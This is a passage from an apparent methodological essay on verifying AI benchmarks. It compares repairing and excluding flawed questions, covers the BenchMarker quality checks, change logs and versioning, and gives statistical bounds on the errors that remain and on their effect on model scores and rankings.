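This policy suits the purpose because the best models of early 2025 made only one or two mistakes on the 274 GSM8K questions that were left, so a single bad question could have doubled a model's error count. Excluding questions also loses little, since many of the sets were random samples from much larger benchmarks and a team could replace an excluded question by drawing another.

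Removing a question also can't introduce a new error, whereas repairing one can. MMLU-Redux reviewers had also checked 100 of the MMLU mathematics questions, and the two teams' answers differed on only one, where an MMLU-Redux reviewer had accidentally replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one.

The weakness of the policy is that it excludes a question with a contradiction that one word would fix, just as it excludes a question that has lost half its text. But anyone who wants to repair the rejected questions can still find them in at least one of the logic sets, because evendrow, the account that publishes the platinum data, set their answers to "None" instead of deleting the questions.

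### Repairing what can be repaired

Zhai and colleagues took the opposite approach in *HLE-Verified*, sorting the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam into 668 verified, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain ones. Another version of their paper gives 641 verified and 1,170 revised. Most of the exam's questions aren't multiple-choice, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what a purely multiple-choice test would need.

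In the first stage, the team decided which items were usable as they stood. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question repeatedly, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts considered all this evidence and accepted an item only if the question and answer seemed sound and free of serious ambiguity. They did not take agreement among the models as proof that a key was right, and they could look at an item again if strong models consistently failed it. A faulty worked solution alone did not disqualify an item, because solutions are not used in scoring.

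In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to each item that seemed fixable. They repaired the question first, then the solution, then the answer. This order makes sense because a later change to the question could make a corrected answer wrong. If a repair would have substantially changed what the item tested, the teams marked the item as non-repairable. Models also suggested repairs. Internal experts then chose one version or combined several, and sent anything still in doubt to the uncertain group. Each uncertain item has labels for the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

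Zhai and colleagues use 19 error types, which they assign to the part of the item where the error began.

| Part | Error types |
|---|---|
| Question (5) | Unclear or contradictory wording; false facts; missing information; conflict with accepted theory; garbled notation |
| Worked solution (10) | Redundant steps; circular reasoning; conflict with known facts; contradictory steps; a rule used where it does not apply; unjustified certainty; missing conditions; plausible reasoning with a hidden error; methods that give different results; garbled notation |
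| Answer (4) | Wrong; incomplete; too vague to check; garbled notation |

Garbled notation was the most common fault in the questions themselves in computer science (95% of such faults), chemistry (57%) and mathematics (40%). An expert can often fix notation in minutes, so removing these items would have wasted good questions.

Some repairs clearly preserved the task. One chemistry question was to identify a lipid bound to a group of three proteins, but the molecular masses given were wrong, so no lipid fitted. With the correct masses, the lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin.

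The repair of one computer science question is more doubtful. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks what share of the words will be accepted in a sanity check that uses the same model for both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because the two roles use slightly different calculations on the chip. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. But people run sanity checks on real software, where small numerical differences occur. The question's writer may have been testing knowledge of these differences, in which case the repair changed what the question tests. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" would at least have made the new answer clearly right.

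### Why the scores rose

Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the original and revised versions, using only the questions without pictures. With the revisions, accuracy rose by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed.

For most models, the gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, as expected if about a quarter of the questions had changed and the rest had stayed in the test as they were. The full-set scores therefore probably still include the uncertain items, whose keys nobody could confirm. Many of the 1,143 revisions also seem to have changed only the worked solution, since 1,143 is nearly half of the exam, not a quarter.

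Since models helped with the repairs, some keys may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. This could explain why Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed items right after revision, when the published figures imply that it got only about 24% of the others. But correct repairs could also produce this gap. An easy question with a wrong key would have passed the exam's filter against questions that models could answer, and models would get it right once someone corrected the key. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to have experts who haven't seen any model's answer solve a sample of the revised items.

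The team also has a conflict of interest, because all its members work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the seven models tested. That model's gains of 8.2 and 34.3 points are ordinary, so the results show no sign of favouritism. Still, a team testing its own company's model should set its rules for repairing and excluding questions before it sees any scores, or let outsiders make the final decisions.

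### When each policy makes sense

Removing badly written questions is better if the test must be almost free of faults and replacements are easy to find, both of which are true for school arithmetic.

Repairing questions is better than excluding them when they are scarce. Few people can write a question at the level of Humanity's Last Exam, and even fewer can check one. If Zhai and colleagues had kept only the questions that passed the first stage, they would have lost nearly three-quarters of the exam. FutureHouse, which audited only biology and chemistry questions, was more selective and released a smaller vetted set, The Decoder reports.

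Most teams would do well to combine the two policies. They can repair a question if the correction is short and someone can check it against a source, and remove it if the repair would take longer than finding and reviewing a new question. Repairs are most worth the effort in subjects that have few questions to spare.

Zhai and colleagues defend caution about doubtful items by arguing that including a flawed item can bias the results, while excluding a valid one mainly reduces coverage "without inducing measurement error". This is true if the excluded items resemble the ones that remain, but otherwise excluding them changes what the average score measures.

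### How exclusion changes what a test covers

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) states that leaving out unresolved items "changes the evaluated population". The table shows an invented test of 1,000 items from which a team excludes 220. The last two rows split the same items by difficulty.

| Items | Before | Excluded | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 | 20 | 480 | 50% | 61.5% |
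| Medicine | 300 | 60 | 240 | 30% | 30.8% |
| Law | 200 | 140 | 60 | 20% | 7.7% |
| Routine | 700 | 10 | 690 | 70% | 88.5% |
| Hard | 300 | 210 | 90 | 30% | 11.5% |

The team has excluded only 22% of the test, but 70% of the law items and 70% of the hard items.

Suppose that model A correctly answers 90% of the mathematics items, 80% of the medicine items and 50% of the law items, while model B answers 80%, 80% and 90%. Suppose also that each model does equally well on the kept and excluded items in a subject. B leads by 82% to 79% before the exclusions, but A leads by 83.8% to 80.8% afterwards, because law items now make up a much smaller share of the test.

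Excluding hard items mostly inflates scores. If a model answers 95% of routine items and 40% of hard ones correctly, its score could rise from 78.5% to 88.7%.

Hard items are more at risk of being excluded, partly because models miss them and reviewers are more likely to read items that models miss. Fewer experts can judge hard items, and those experts disagree more often. Most of BioEVAL's withheld items were hard.

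Some subjects are also harder to verify than others. Zhai and colleagues limited the second stage to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where an independent expert can usually confirm an answer. Among the items that failed the first stage, more than 92% of those in mathematics and in biology and medicine had a valid question, compared with 22% to 30% in physics, engineering, the humanities and the "other" category. Most of the rest in those four categories were uncertain rather than known to be wrong. A test that uses only the verified and revised items therefore probably covers much less engineering and humanities than the original exam.

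GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag, is the clearest real example of excluding questions. The table shows how many items Chizhov and colleagues kept from each of HellaSwag's two sources.

| Source | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow articles | 6,799 | 1,498 | 22% |
| Video descriptions | 3,243 | 27 | 0.8% |

Video descriptions made up about a third of the old test but less than 2% of the new one, so the new test barely measures whether a model can predict what happens next in an everyday scene.

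Much of this loss was avoidable. The filters removed 8,517 items, but a language model had flagged at most 2,491 of them for a wrong answer key or several correct answers. The filters removed the other 6,000 or more for reasons such as bad grammar, uneven answer lengths or an answer that models could find without the opening. A copy-editor could have saved many of the ungrammatical items. Chizhov and colleagues later acknowledged that filtering HellaSwag by their own checks would leave only "a narrow set of specifically formatted tutorials".

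### Making up for lost items

The best remedy is to replace each excluded item with one of similar difficulty on the same subject. If the team began with a random sample of a larger benchmark, it can draw another item from that subject. Otherwise, someone has to write a new one. Either way, the replacement needs the same review as every other item, because it may also have faults.

The success rate on an excluded question is a poor guide for matching its difficulty, because a wrong answer key makes an easy question look hard. Asking experts how difficult the question was meant to be is safer. If the experts think the question has a right answer, a team could also estimate the difficulty from how often models give that answer.

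If replacements are not available, the team can weight a model's accuracy in each subject by that subject's share of the original test, much as Gema and colleagues weighted MMLU's error rates. In the invented example, model A then scores 79% (0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%) and model B scores 82%, the same as before the exclusions. The same method works for levels of difficulty.

Weighting corrects the balance between subjects but can't restore the lost information. A model's score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 law questions, and about 13 with 60. Weighting also relies on the remaining questions being typical of their subject. If the team excluded all the law questions on contracts, the weighted score still won't cover contracts.

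Weighting would be nearly useless for GoldenSwag. Each of the 27 remaining video items would have to represent 120 of the original ones, and a model's accuracy on them can have a margin of error of 19 points. When so few items remain, it is more honest to say that the test no longer covers the subject.

Whichever remedy the team chooses, it should publish the number of items excluded from each subject and the reason for each exclusion. Sun and colleagues report both. They excluded only 3 of the 317 questions about locating objects in space, compared with 279 of the other 1,747. The overall exclusion rate of 14% would not have shown this difference.

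The team should also show how much the uncertain items could change a model's score. If a model answers half of the 1,811 verified and revised questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, its score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 36% to 64%, depending on the 689 uncertain ones. The true score is unlikely to be near either end.

Comparisons between the old and new versions of a test also need care. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* notes that a filtered test may differ from the original in content and difficulty as well as quality. Comparing it with a random selection of the same size rules out chance, but not these other differences. The survey recommends pairing each repaired item with its original, keeping the range of tasks the same, and retesting every model. This is possible only for repaired items, which is another reason to prefer a sound repair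 to exclusion.

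## Re-checking repaired questions and publishing the new version

A repaired question needs the full expert review again, because a change to one part can create a fault in another. Reviewers who read only the changed words could miss it.

Suppose a question reads "Which planet has the most known moons?", with Jupiter marked correct and Saturn among the other options. An editor adds "as of 2023" because Jupiter held the record for about three months early that year. But astronomers announced dozens of new moons of Saturn that May, so the revised question has two defensible answers. A reviewer who looks up the dates will notice the problem, but the editor probably won't, because they have already checked the dates and accepted the fix.

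### Who should review a repair

For the same reason, the person who repaired a question should not review the repair. In a small team, two editors can check each other's repairs.

A team that reviews its own benchmark can also leave many old faults in place. *SALUS* (2026) presents a tool for auditing BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Its developers reviewed 200 random tasks by hand and judged 68 of them wrong. When BIRD's own team updated the benchmark in November 2025, they changed 21 of the 68 and left the other 47 alone. (They might dispute some of the 47, and a changed task isn't necessarily a correct one.)

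*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) suggests a way to test whether rewording has worked. Less ambiguous wording should measurably change both the agreement between reviewers and the number who decline to answer. A team could give the old versions of its repaired items to one group and the new versions to another, then compare the two groups' kappas.

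Even a careful repair can change how hard a question is. *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical policy, scored open questions by exact match, so the program rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". Its developer converted eleven such questions to multiple choice. On nine of them, the number of times a model was marked wrong both with and without the relevant rule in front of it fell from 107 to 16. Software that ignored capitals, dashes and articles would have accepted only 25 of the 107 answers. Most of the others were paraphrases, but recognising an answer in a list is also easier than recalling it, and the data can't show how much of the drop came from fairer scoring and how much from easier questions.

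### The three checks in BenchMarker

Software can help with the second review, mainly by pointing to new faults that nobody was looking for. *BenchMarker*, the most thorough attempt at this for multiple-choice items, surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

The toolkit runs three checks, each with a language model as the judge:

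1. For contamination, it searches the web for the stem and the key, and the judge decides whether the same or nearly the same item appears on any of the pages. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count.
2. For shortcuts, three models take the choices-only test, which the item fails only if they find the key without working out the question.
3. For writing errors, the judge applies 19 rules one at a time. Each prompt defines one rule and gives three items that break it and three that don't.

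The rules come from a 2006 study of nursing exams by Tarrant and colleagues. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| A clear question | One focused question; the whole problem in the stem; unambiguous wording; no irrelevant information; no vague terms such as "usually"; no negative stems; no blanks |
| One right answer | A single best answer; no options that combine others, such as "A and B only"; no "all of the above"; no "none of the above" |
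| No clues to the key | Options that fit the stem's grammar; options of similar length; no words from the stem repeated in the key; no logical clues; no key that combines elements of several distractors; no absolute terms such as "always" |
| Usable options | Plausible distractors; numbers in ascending order |

Only a few of these rules concern whether the answer key is correct. Putting numbers in order helps students but probably matters little to a model. Every cloze item would fail the rule against blanks, so anyone checking a cloze test should turn that rule off.

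### Agreement with people

The developers compared the judges with 8,042 human labels. The table shows results for the models that agreed best with people on the benchmark items.

| Check | Judge | Labels | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 229 | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 271 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in benchmark items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,419 | 82% | 0.53 |
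| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,123 | 86% | 0.33 |

The 86% for student exams is lower than the 92.5% a program would score by never reporting an error, since only 7.5% of those labels record one. An older tool tuned on the same exams reached a kappa of 0.48.

The human labels also have limits. For the benchmark items, one computer science researcher labelled each set and a second re-labelled a sample, agreeing with the first at least 84% of the time. These labels are good enough for judging grammar or finding a question online, but weaker for deciding whether a medical question has two right answers. For that, the judge should be compared with doctors.

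### Twelve benchmarks

The developers then ran the checks on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and gave the same items to ten models. The last two columns show the models' average accuracy on items that break at least two writing rules and on items that break one or none.

| Benchmark | Source of items | Found online | Shortcut | Two or more writing errors | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
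|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Exams | 17% | 20% | 44% | 68% | 81% |
| ARC | Exams | 39% | 6% | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| MMLU | Exams | 45% | 9% | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| SAT | Exams | 24% | 21% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 96% | 77% | 89% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4% | 21% | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 5% | 20% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 97% | 60% | 70% |
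| SocialIQA | Crowdworkers | 0% | 23% | 95% | 79% | 97% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and models | 6% | 10% | 77% | 45% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 47% | 6% | 97% | 77% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | A model | 0% | 14% | 100% | 78% | None left |

Exam questions break far fewer writing rules, but they are much more likely to be online, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites. Apart from the exams, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with the help of models, has the fewest writing errors.

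Accuracy is lower on the badly written items in all eleven benchmarks where a comparison is possible. Some of the gaps are based on very few items. For example, only about a dozen of the 409 TruthfulQA items in the audit broke fewer than two rules.

Bad writing may mislead the models. Another explanation is that difficult questions tend to have longer stems and more complicated options, which give them more chances to break a rule. In the exam-based benchmarks, the most common violation was including irrelevant information, which occurred in 36% of items. Many school word problems include extra details on purpose, to test whether students can ignore them.

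### Better measurement or an easier test?

Removing the items with two or more writing errors changed the order of the top six models. For comparison, the developers averaged results over 100 random subsets of the same size. The table gives each model's accuracy, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | All items | At most one writing error | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
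| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) | 87.2% (5) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 92.7% (5) | 86.8% (6) |

Two models moved by two places, while no model moved by more than one with the random subset. A statistical test showed that the reordering was larger than expected from random removal. Removing the items with shortcuts, or those found online, did not change the order of the ten models.

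The clean items are also easier, so their ranking of the models isn't necessarily more accurate. The random subset doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty, because it matches the clean subset in size but not in difficulty. It does seem to match the clean subset's mix of benchmarks. A plain random sample should give GPT-5 about the same score as all the items, but GPT-5 scores 3.8 points higher on the random subset, which suggests that both subsets contain mostly exam questions. If so, nearly half of GPT-5's eight-point gain on the clean items comes from the change of mix.

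The new first place could also be due to chance. The clean subset can't have many more than 1,600 items, so Gemini's lead of 0.3 points is about five questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fall to fourth, because it trails GPT-5 by 2.1 points on the clean items, or over 30 questions.

One result slightly supports the better-measurement view. The developers fitted curves like those of Land and Bikel, in which a steeper curve means that an item separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. The average steepness was 1.33 for items with at most one writing error and 1.27 for the rest. *BenchMarker* reports these figures but describes the result the other way round in its text. The difference is small, and ten models are too few to fit such curves reliably.

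The ranking experiment is good evidence that badly written items affect rankings, but weak evidence about which ranking is right. To investigate this, researchers could repair the wording of the removed items without changing what they test, then run the models again. If the models ranked in the same order on the repaired items as on the clean ones, the writing errors would be the likely cause of the original difference in rankings.

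### Earlier repairs under the same checks

The developers also compared three revised benchmarks with their originals. MMLU-Redux differed from MMLU by about one percentage point or less on each of the three checks. The table shows the larger changes in MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag. All these figures are predictions by a model judge, and no expert confirmed them.

| Revision | Fault | Before | After |
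|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | A distractor that is in fact correct | 10% | 22% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | An implausible distractor | 7% | 17% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Several correct answers | 18% | 4% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Grammatical mismatch | 68% | 79% |

The rise in MMLU-Pro is plausible because a language model wrote most of the extra distractors. But the judge's errors may inflate it. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sound distractors, it would flag about 3% of sound four-option items and 9% of sound ten-option items. That difference of about six percentage points is half of the increase. MMLU-Pro also contains many questions that were never in MMLU.

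GoldenSwag is a filtered subset of HellaSwag. *BenchMarker* describes GoldenSwag's grammatical mismatches as something the revision added, but deleting items can't add a fault to the ones that remain. If the percentages hold for each full benchmark, the number of items with a mismatch fell from about 6,800 to about 1,200. The share of items with a mismatch rose because the filters removed a larger proportion of the items without one.

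Comparing each repaired item with its earlier version avoids this confusion. If the item followed a rule before the repair but breaks it afterwards, a reviewer should read the item again.

### Estimating the errors that remain

When the repairs are finished, the team should draw a random sample from the whole revised benchmark and have experts review it. If a share *p* of the items are flawed, the chance of finding no flawed items among *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives at least a 5% chance of this is:

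p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 items finds no flaws, the upper 95% bound on the flaw rate is 1.0%. This is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, so it doesn't mean that 1% of the items are flawed.

If the reviewers do find flaws, the Wilson interval gives a range:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that is flawed, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

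| Flawed items in 300 | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.2–2.4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.7–3.8% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 2.3–6.9% |

The first row ends at 1.3% instead of 1.0% because the interval is two-sided and uses an approximation.

These calculations assume that the reviewers notice every flaw. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1.25%. A team can measure the share they notice by mixing some of the original, unrepaired items into the sample without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they catch.

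The calculations also assume that flaws occur independently. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark of actions in first-person videos, reports that 724 of 756 audited samples passed every check, but calls the resulting interval only descriptive because many samples came from the same videos. Test questions copied from one exam paper raise the same problem. If 300 items come from 30 papers and copying errors usually affect a whole paper, the sample is closer to 30 independent observations than to 300, and finding no flaws would give an upper bound near 10%.

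Finally, the team has to choose the sample size in advance. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 questions will contain no errors about 5% of the time. A team that keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors has a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts, even if it repairs nothing else. It should therefore publish the results of every round. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares fixed-sample methods with confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to stay valid however often the team checks them and whenever it stops. They suit a team that wants to stop as soon as its estimate is precise enough.

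The bound also limits how far the remaining errors can distort a score. *UniCode* (2025), a programming benchmark, gives the expected score as (1 − α)p + αq, where α is the share of faulty tasks, *p* is the model's success rate on sound tasks and *q* is its rate on faulty ones. With α at 6%, *p* at 80% and *q* at 50%, the score is 78.2%, or 1.8 points too low. The error cannot exceed α, so if at most 1% of the items are flawed, a model's score is off by at most one point. A half-point lead over another model could still come from the flawed items alone.

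### Why VIRA-Bench's two groups need separate counts

Audits often combine a random sample with items that seem likely to be faulty. *VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,326 multiple-choice questions about videos of online tutoring. Three experts in education and language teaching reviewed 300 random questions and 60 considered high-risk, either because they relied heavily on inference or because two checking models had disagreed on them.

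| Group | Reviewed | Accepted unchanged | Revised | Removed | Needed a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 288 | 10 | 2 | 4.0% |
| High-risk | 60 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Both together | 360 | 340 | 16 | 4 | 5.6% |

The combined figure depends on how many high-risk items the team chose to read, so it describes neither the benchmark nor the high-risk items. If the team had read 300 high-risk items and found the same rate, the combined figure would have been 8.7% for the same benchmark.

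Wang and colleagues pool the groups anyway. From 4 removals in 360 questions, they calculate an interval of 0.4% to 2.8% and conclude that fewer than 37 of the benchmark's questions are defective. The random group alone gives 0.2% to 2.4%, so pooling changes the interval only slightly. The calculation also ignores questions that needed rewording, which is a bigger problem. The experts corrected the questions they read, but they did not read the other 966. At the random group's rate of 4.0%, about 39 of those still need a change (range roughly 22 to 66).

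To use both groups, a team has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of the benchmark. If high-risk items make up 10% of the benchmark and the random sample comes from the other 90%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 13.3%, or 4.9%. A team can also sample every group in proportion to its size, as *Governance by Evidence* (2025) did when it drew 1,000 records for an audit of 19,405 publications from two databases.

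The experts in the VIRA-Bench audit also saw the answer key while they judged each question, which may have made them too lenient. In a separate exercise to measure human performance, three experts answered 200 of the questions themselves, and their majority answer differed from the key on 18. Some of these disagreements were surely the experts' mistakes, but 9% is a lot for a benchmark whose audit removed about 1% of the questions, and someone should reread those 18 questions.

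Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to independently solve 1,000 of the 2,000 multiple-choice questions in *DisastQA*, a benchmark on disaster management, and 954 answers matched the key. They treat this as confirmation that the keys are objectively correct. Having experts solve the questions is a better check than showing them the key, but the 46 mismatches don't give a direct error rate, since some may be the solvers' errors and some matches may be lucky guesses. The same five researchers did all the annotation and verification, so they may have been solving questions they had edited.

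### What a change log should contain

Readers need enough information to check each repair and to know which test a score came from. The table shows how a change log could record the factoring item repaired earlier. The identifier, the new option B and the votes are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | hsmath-0147 |
| Changed in | Version 2.0 |
| Old stem | Factor 36 − 9x² |
| New stem | Factor 36 − 9x² completely over the integers |
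| Old option B | (−3x + 6)(3x + 6) |
| New option B | 9(2 − x)² |
| Key | C, unchanged |
| Reason | A, B and C were all valid factorisations, and A and B were the same expression |
| Evidence | Worked solution |
| Votes on the old version | Two of two reviewers found several correct answers |
| Votes on the new version | Two of two new reviewers chose C before seeing the key |

Each item should keep its identifier permanently. If a team uses row numbers and deletes row 12, every later item gets a new number and old results no longer match the right items. Excluded items should remain in the log with their text, votes and reasons, so that someone who finds the missing picture or equation can restore them.

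Bench Labs' *Dataset cleanup v2* is a small example. It lists duplicates removed from two sets of questions, which shrank from 269 to 238 and from 155 to 143. It also explains the repair of an item on the barber paradox, in which two options had earned full marks. One of them, "the barber does not exist", now gets half marks. All the existing scores remain visible, labelled as out of date and linked to the older data. The log would be more helpful if it listed the "handful" of reworded duplicates it reports removing. If the two barber options mean the same thing, as the log's word "restatement" suggests, deleting one would have been a cleaner repair than giving it half marks.

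### Versions, hashes and scoring code

Readers can identify their release by its version number and confirm it with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, defines each release by a list of task hashes and fixed versions of its software. When something needs correcting, its developers issue a new list and leave the old one unchanged.

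Benchmarks differ in how they number versions after correcting an answer. *EvEMTBench* (2026), which tests machine learning for power grids, requires a new version whenever labels or metrics change, but not when someone adds a baseline. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) treats corrections as the smallest kind of update, changing only the third part of the version number. A corrected answer key can change every score, but software users usually take such a small update to mean that nothing they rely on has changed. When *AusClinBench* corrected its rheumatic fever key in version 1.4.1, every model's score moved by 0.7 points, some up and some down. It is safer to use a larger version change for anything that affects scoring, and to state whether old and new scores are comparable.

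The scoring code needs a version number too. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), on a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers, describes separate versions for the task, the data, the tested model and the code. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates why code versions matter, using τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents whose users can re-grade old results with new code. One release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and the change log listed the fixes without any warning that scores were no longer comparable. Re-grading 800 old attempts flipped 77 verdicts, changed the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points and reversed the order of two models. In the telecom tasks, re-grading lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without producing an error message.

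Re-grading is reliable only if the question the model saw has not changed. For the rheumatic fever item, the *AusClinBench* developer could apply the new key to the stored answers. Nineteen of the 28 models had given the current rule and been marked wrong. But the test also had a condition in which models were shown the relevant rule, and for this item they had been shown the outdated one. The developer discarded those answers because a new key could not make them usable.

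If the wording or options have changed, the team has to run the models again on both versions. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this for a test of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, although the repairs affected only about 14% of the tasks. Without the second run, a reader comparing a newer model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's old score would credit the newer model with eight points that came from the repairs. Reporting the scores on unchanged items separately also helps. Any change in those scores comes from chance or from the way the models ran, so it shows how much of the overall difference to discount.

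### Openness and leaked answers

A complete change log is also good material for training a model to pass the test, because it pairs the trickiest questions with their corrected answers and an explanation. Models learn from web pages, so they could learn these answers from a log published online.

How much this matters is uncertain. The ten models tested for *BenchMarker* scored 81% on items that the toolkit found online and 76% on the others. On MMLU, they scored 85% and 75%. Memorised answers are one likely reason for the gap, but popular study questions may also be easier.

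For an old public benchmark such as MMLU, the team should publish everything. The questions and old keys have been online for years, so hiding the corrections would protect little and would stop others from checking them. It makes sense to test the leading models shortly before publication. A model that gives the old, wrong answers far more often than other models has probably memorised them, and this will be harder to detect once models have been trained on the corrections.

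A new test has more to protect. *AusClinBench* publishes 30 of its 142 items and holds back the rest. A team can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter the files out of their training data and researchers check whether they did. The string works only if developers cooperate and everyone who copies the questions copies it too.

A team can publish a hash of the private file to prove later that it hasn't quietly changed any answer keys. It should hash the whole file at once, or add a long random code to each item before hashing the items separately. Otherwise, anyone with a public question and a hash of its answer letter could try A, B, C and D until one matched.

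None of this lets readers judge whether the private answer keys are right. The rheumatic fever item is one of the 30 public ones, so any doctor can look up the guideline and check the correction. The other 112 items are private, and their keys depend on one general practitioner's judgement. A team that keeps items private should let outside experts read a random sample in confidence, and publish how many flaws the experts find.

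## What verification does to scores, rankings and validity

How much a model's score changes when a team corrects a benchmark depends on how many items were flawed and how the model answered them.

### How flawed items enter a score

The formula that *UniCode* gives for programming tasks also works for test questions. Let *r* be the share of flawed items in a test, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *b* the rate at which its answers match the key on the flawed ones. The sound items add (1 − r)a to the score, and the flawed ones add rb:

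observed accuracy = (1 − r)a + rb

Only *a* measures what the model knows. The value of *b* depends largely on the kind of fault. The table combines the estimated share of each fault in MMLU with guesses about a model that knows the subjects well and has never seen the answer keys.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Assumed rate of matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 70% |
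| No correct answer | 0.62% | 25% |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 50% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 0% |

With these guesses, *b* is about 46%. A model that got every sound item right would then score about 96.5% on MMLU.

If *b* is the same for all models, flawed items narrow the gaps between them slightly but leave the order alone. With 6% flawed items, a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.9. The order can change only if the models differ in *b*, as in this invented example with r = 6%:

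| Model | Sound items (*a*) | Flawed items (*b*) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 20% | 0.94 × 92% + 0.06 × 20% = 87.7% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 60% = 88.2% |

Model B comes out half a point ahead, although A is better on the items that have a right answer.

In general, if A leads by *d* points on the sound items and B leads by *e* points on the flawed ones, B will have the higher score when the share of flawed items, *r*, is greater than *d* / (*d* + *e*). Here *d* is 2 and *e* is 40, so the threshold is 2 / 42, or 4.8%. The reversal would therefore happen at MMLU's estimated error rate of 6.49% but not at 4%. A longer test would not prevent it if the share of flawed items stayed the same.

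### How memorised keys raise *b*

Memorised answers could produce a 40-point difference in *b*. Suppose B has memorised the keys to half the test, and would otherwise get 80% of the sound items right and match the key on 20% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy on sound items is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 80%, or 90%, and its *b* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 20%, or 60%, as in the table.

Removing the flawed items puts A back ahead of B, but B's score is still 90%, and it would get only 80% on questions it had never seen. Verification removes the credit a model gets for memorising wrong answers from the key, but not the credit for memorising correct ones, which is probably the larger problem.

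The clearest measured case of a high *b* is the Skywork reward model, which matched suspected wrong labels on tests of chatbot responses 40 percentage points more often than similar models did. On a test with 5% wrong labels, that difference would raise its score by 2 points. On factual multiple-choice tests, Land and Bikel found that reward models matched wrong keys about as often as other models did. They also note that a model can match wrong labels because it follows the same rule that produced them, such as a preference for short answers. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, so outsiders can't check why it matched the suspected wrong labels.

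The evidence that models memorised wrong keys in MMLU is weaker than it first appears. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where models did no worse on flawed items than on sound ones. Of the 18 flawed law items in their sample, only 2 had wrong keys, while 11 had several correct answers. Of the 13 flawed formal logic items, 1 had a wrong key and 9 had several correct answers. When two options are correct and the key is one of them, a model that knows the subject will match the key about half the time without having memorised the test. Virology would be a much better subject in which to look for memorisation, because most of its flawed items had wrong keys.

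### What 940 items can show

Suppose that the test in the example had 1,000 items and the team excluded the 60 flawed ones. A model's score on the remaining 940 still depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

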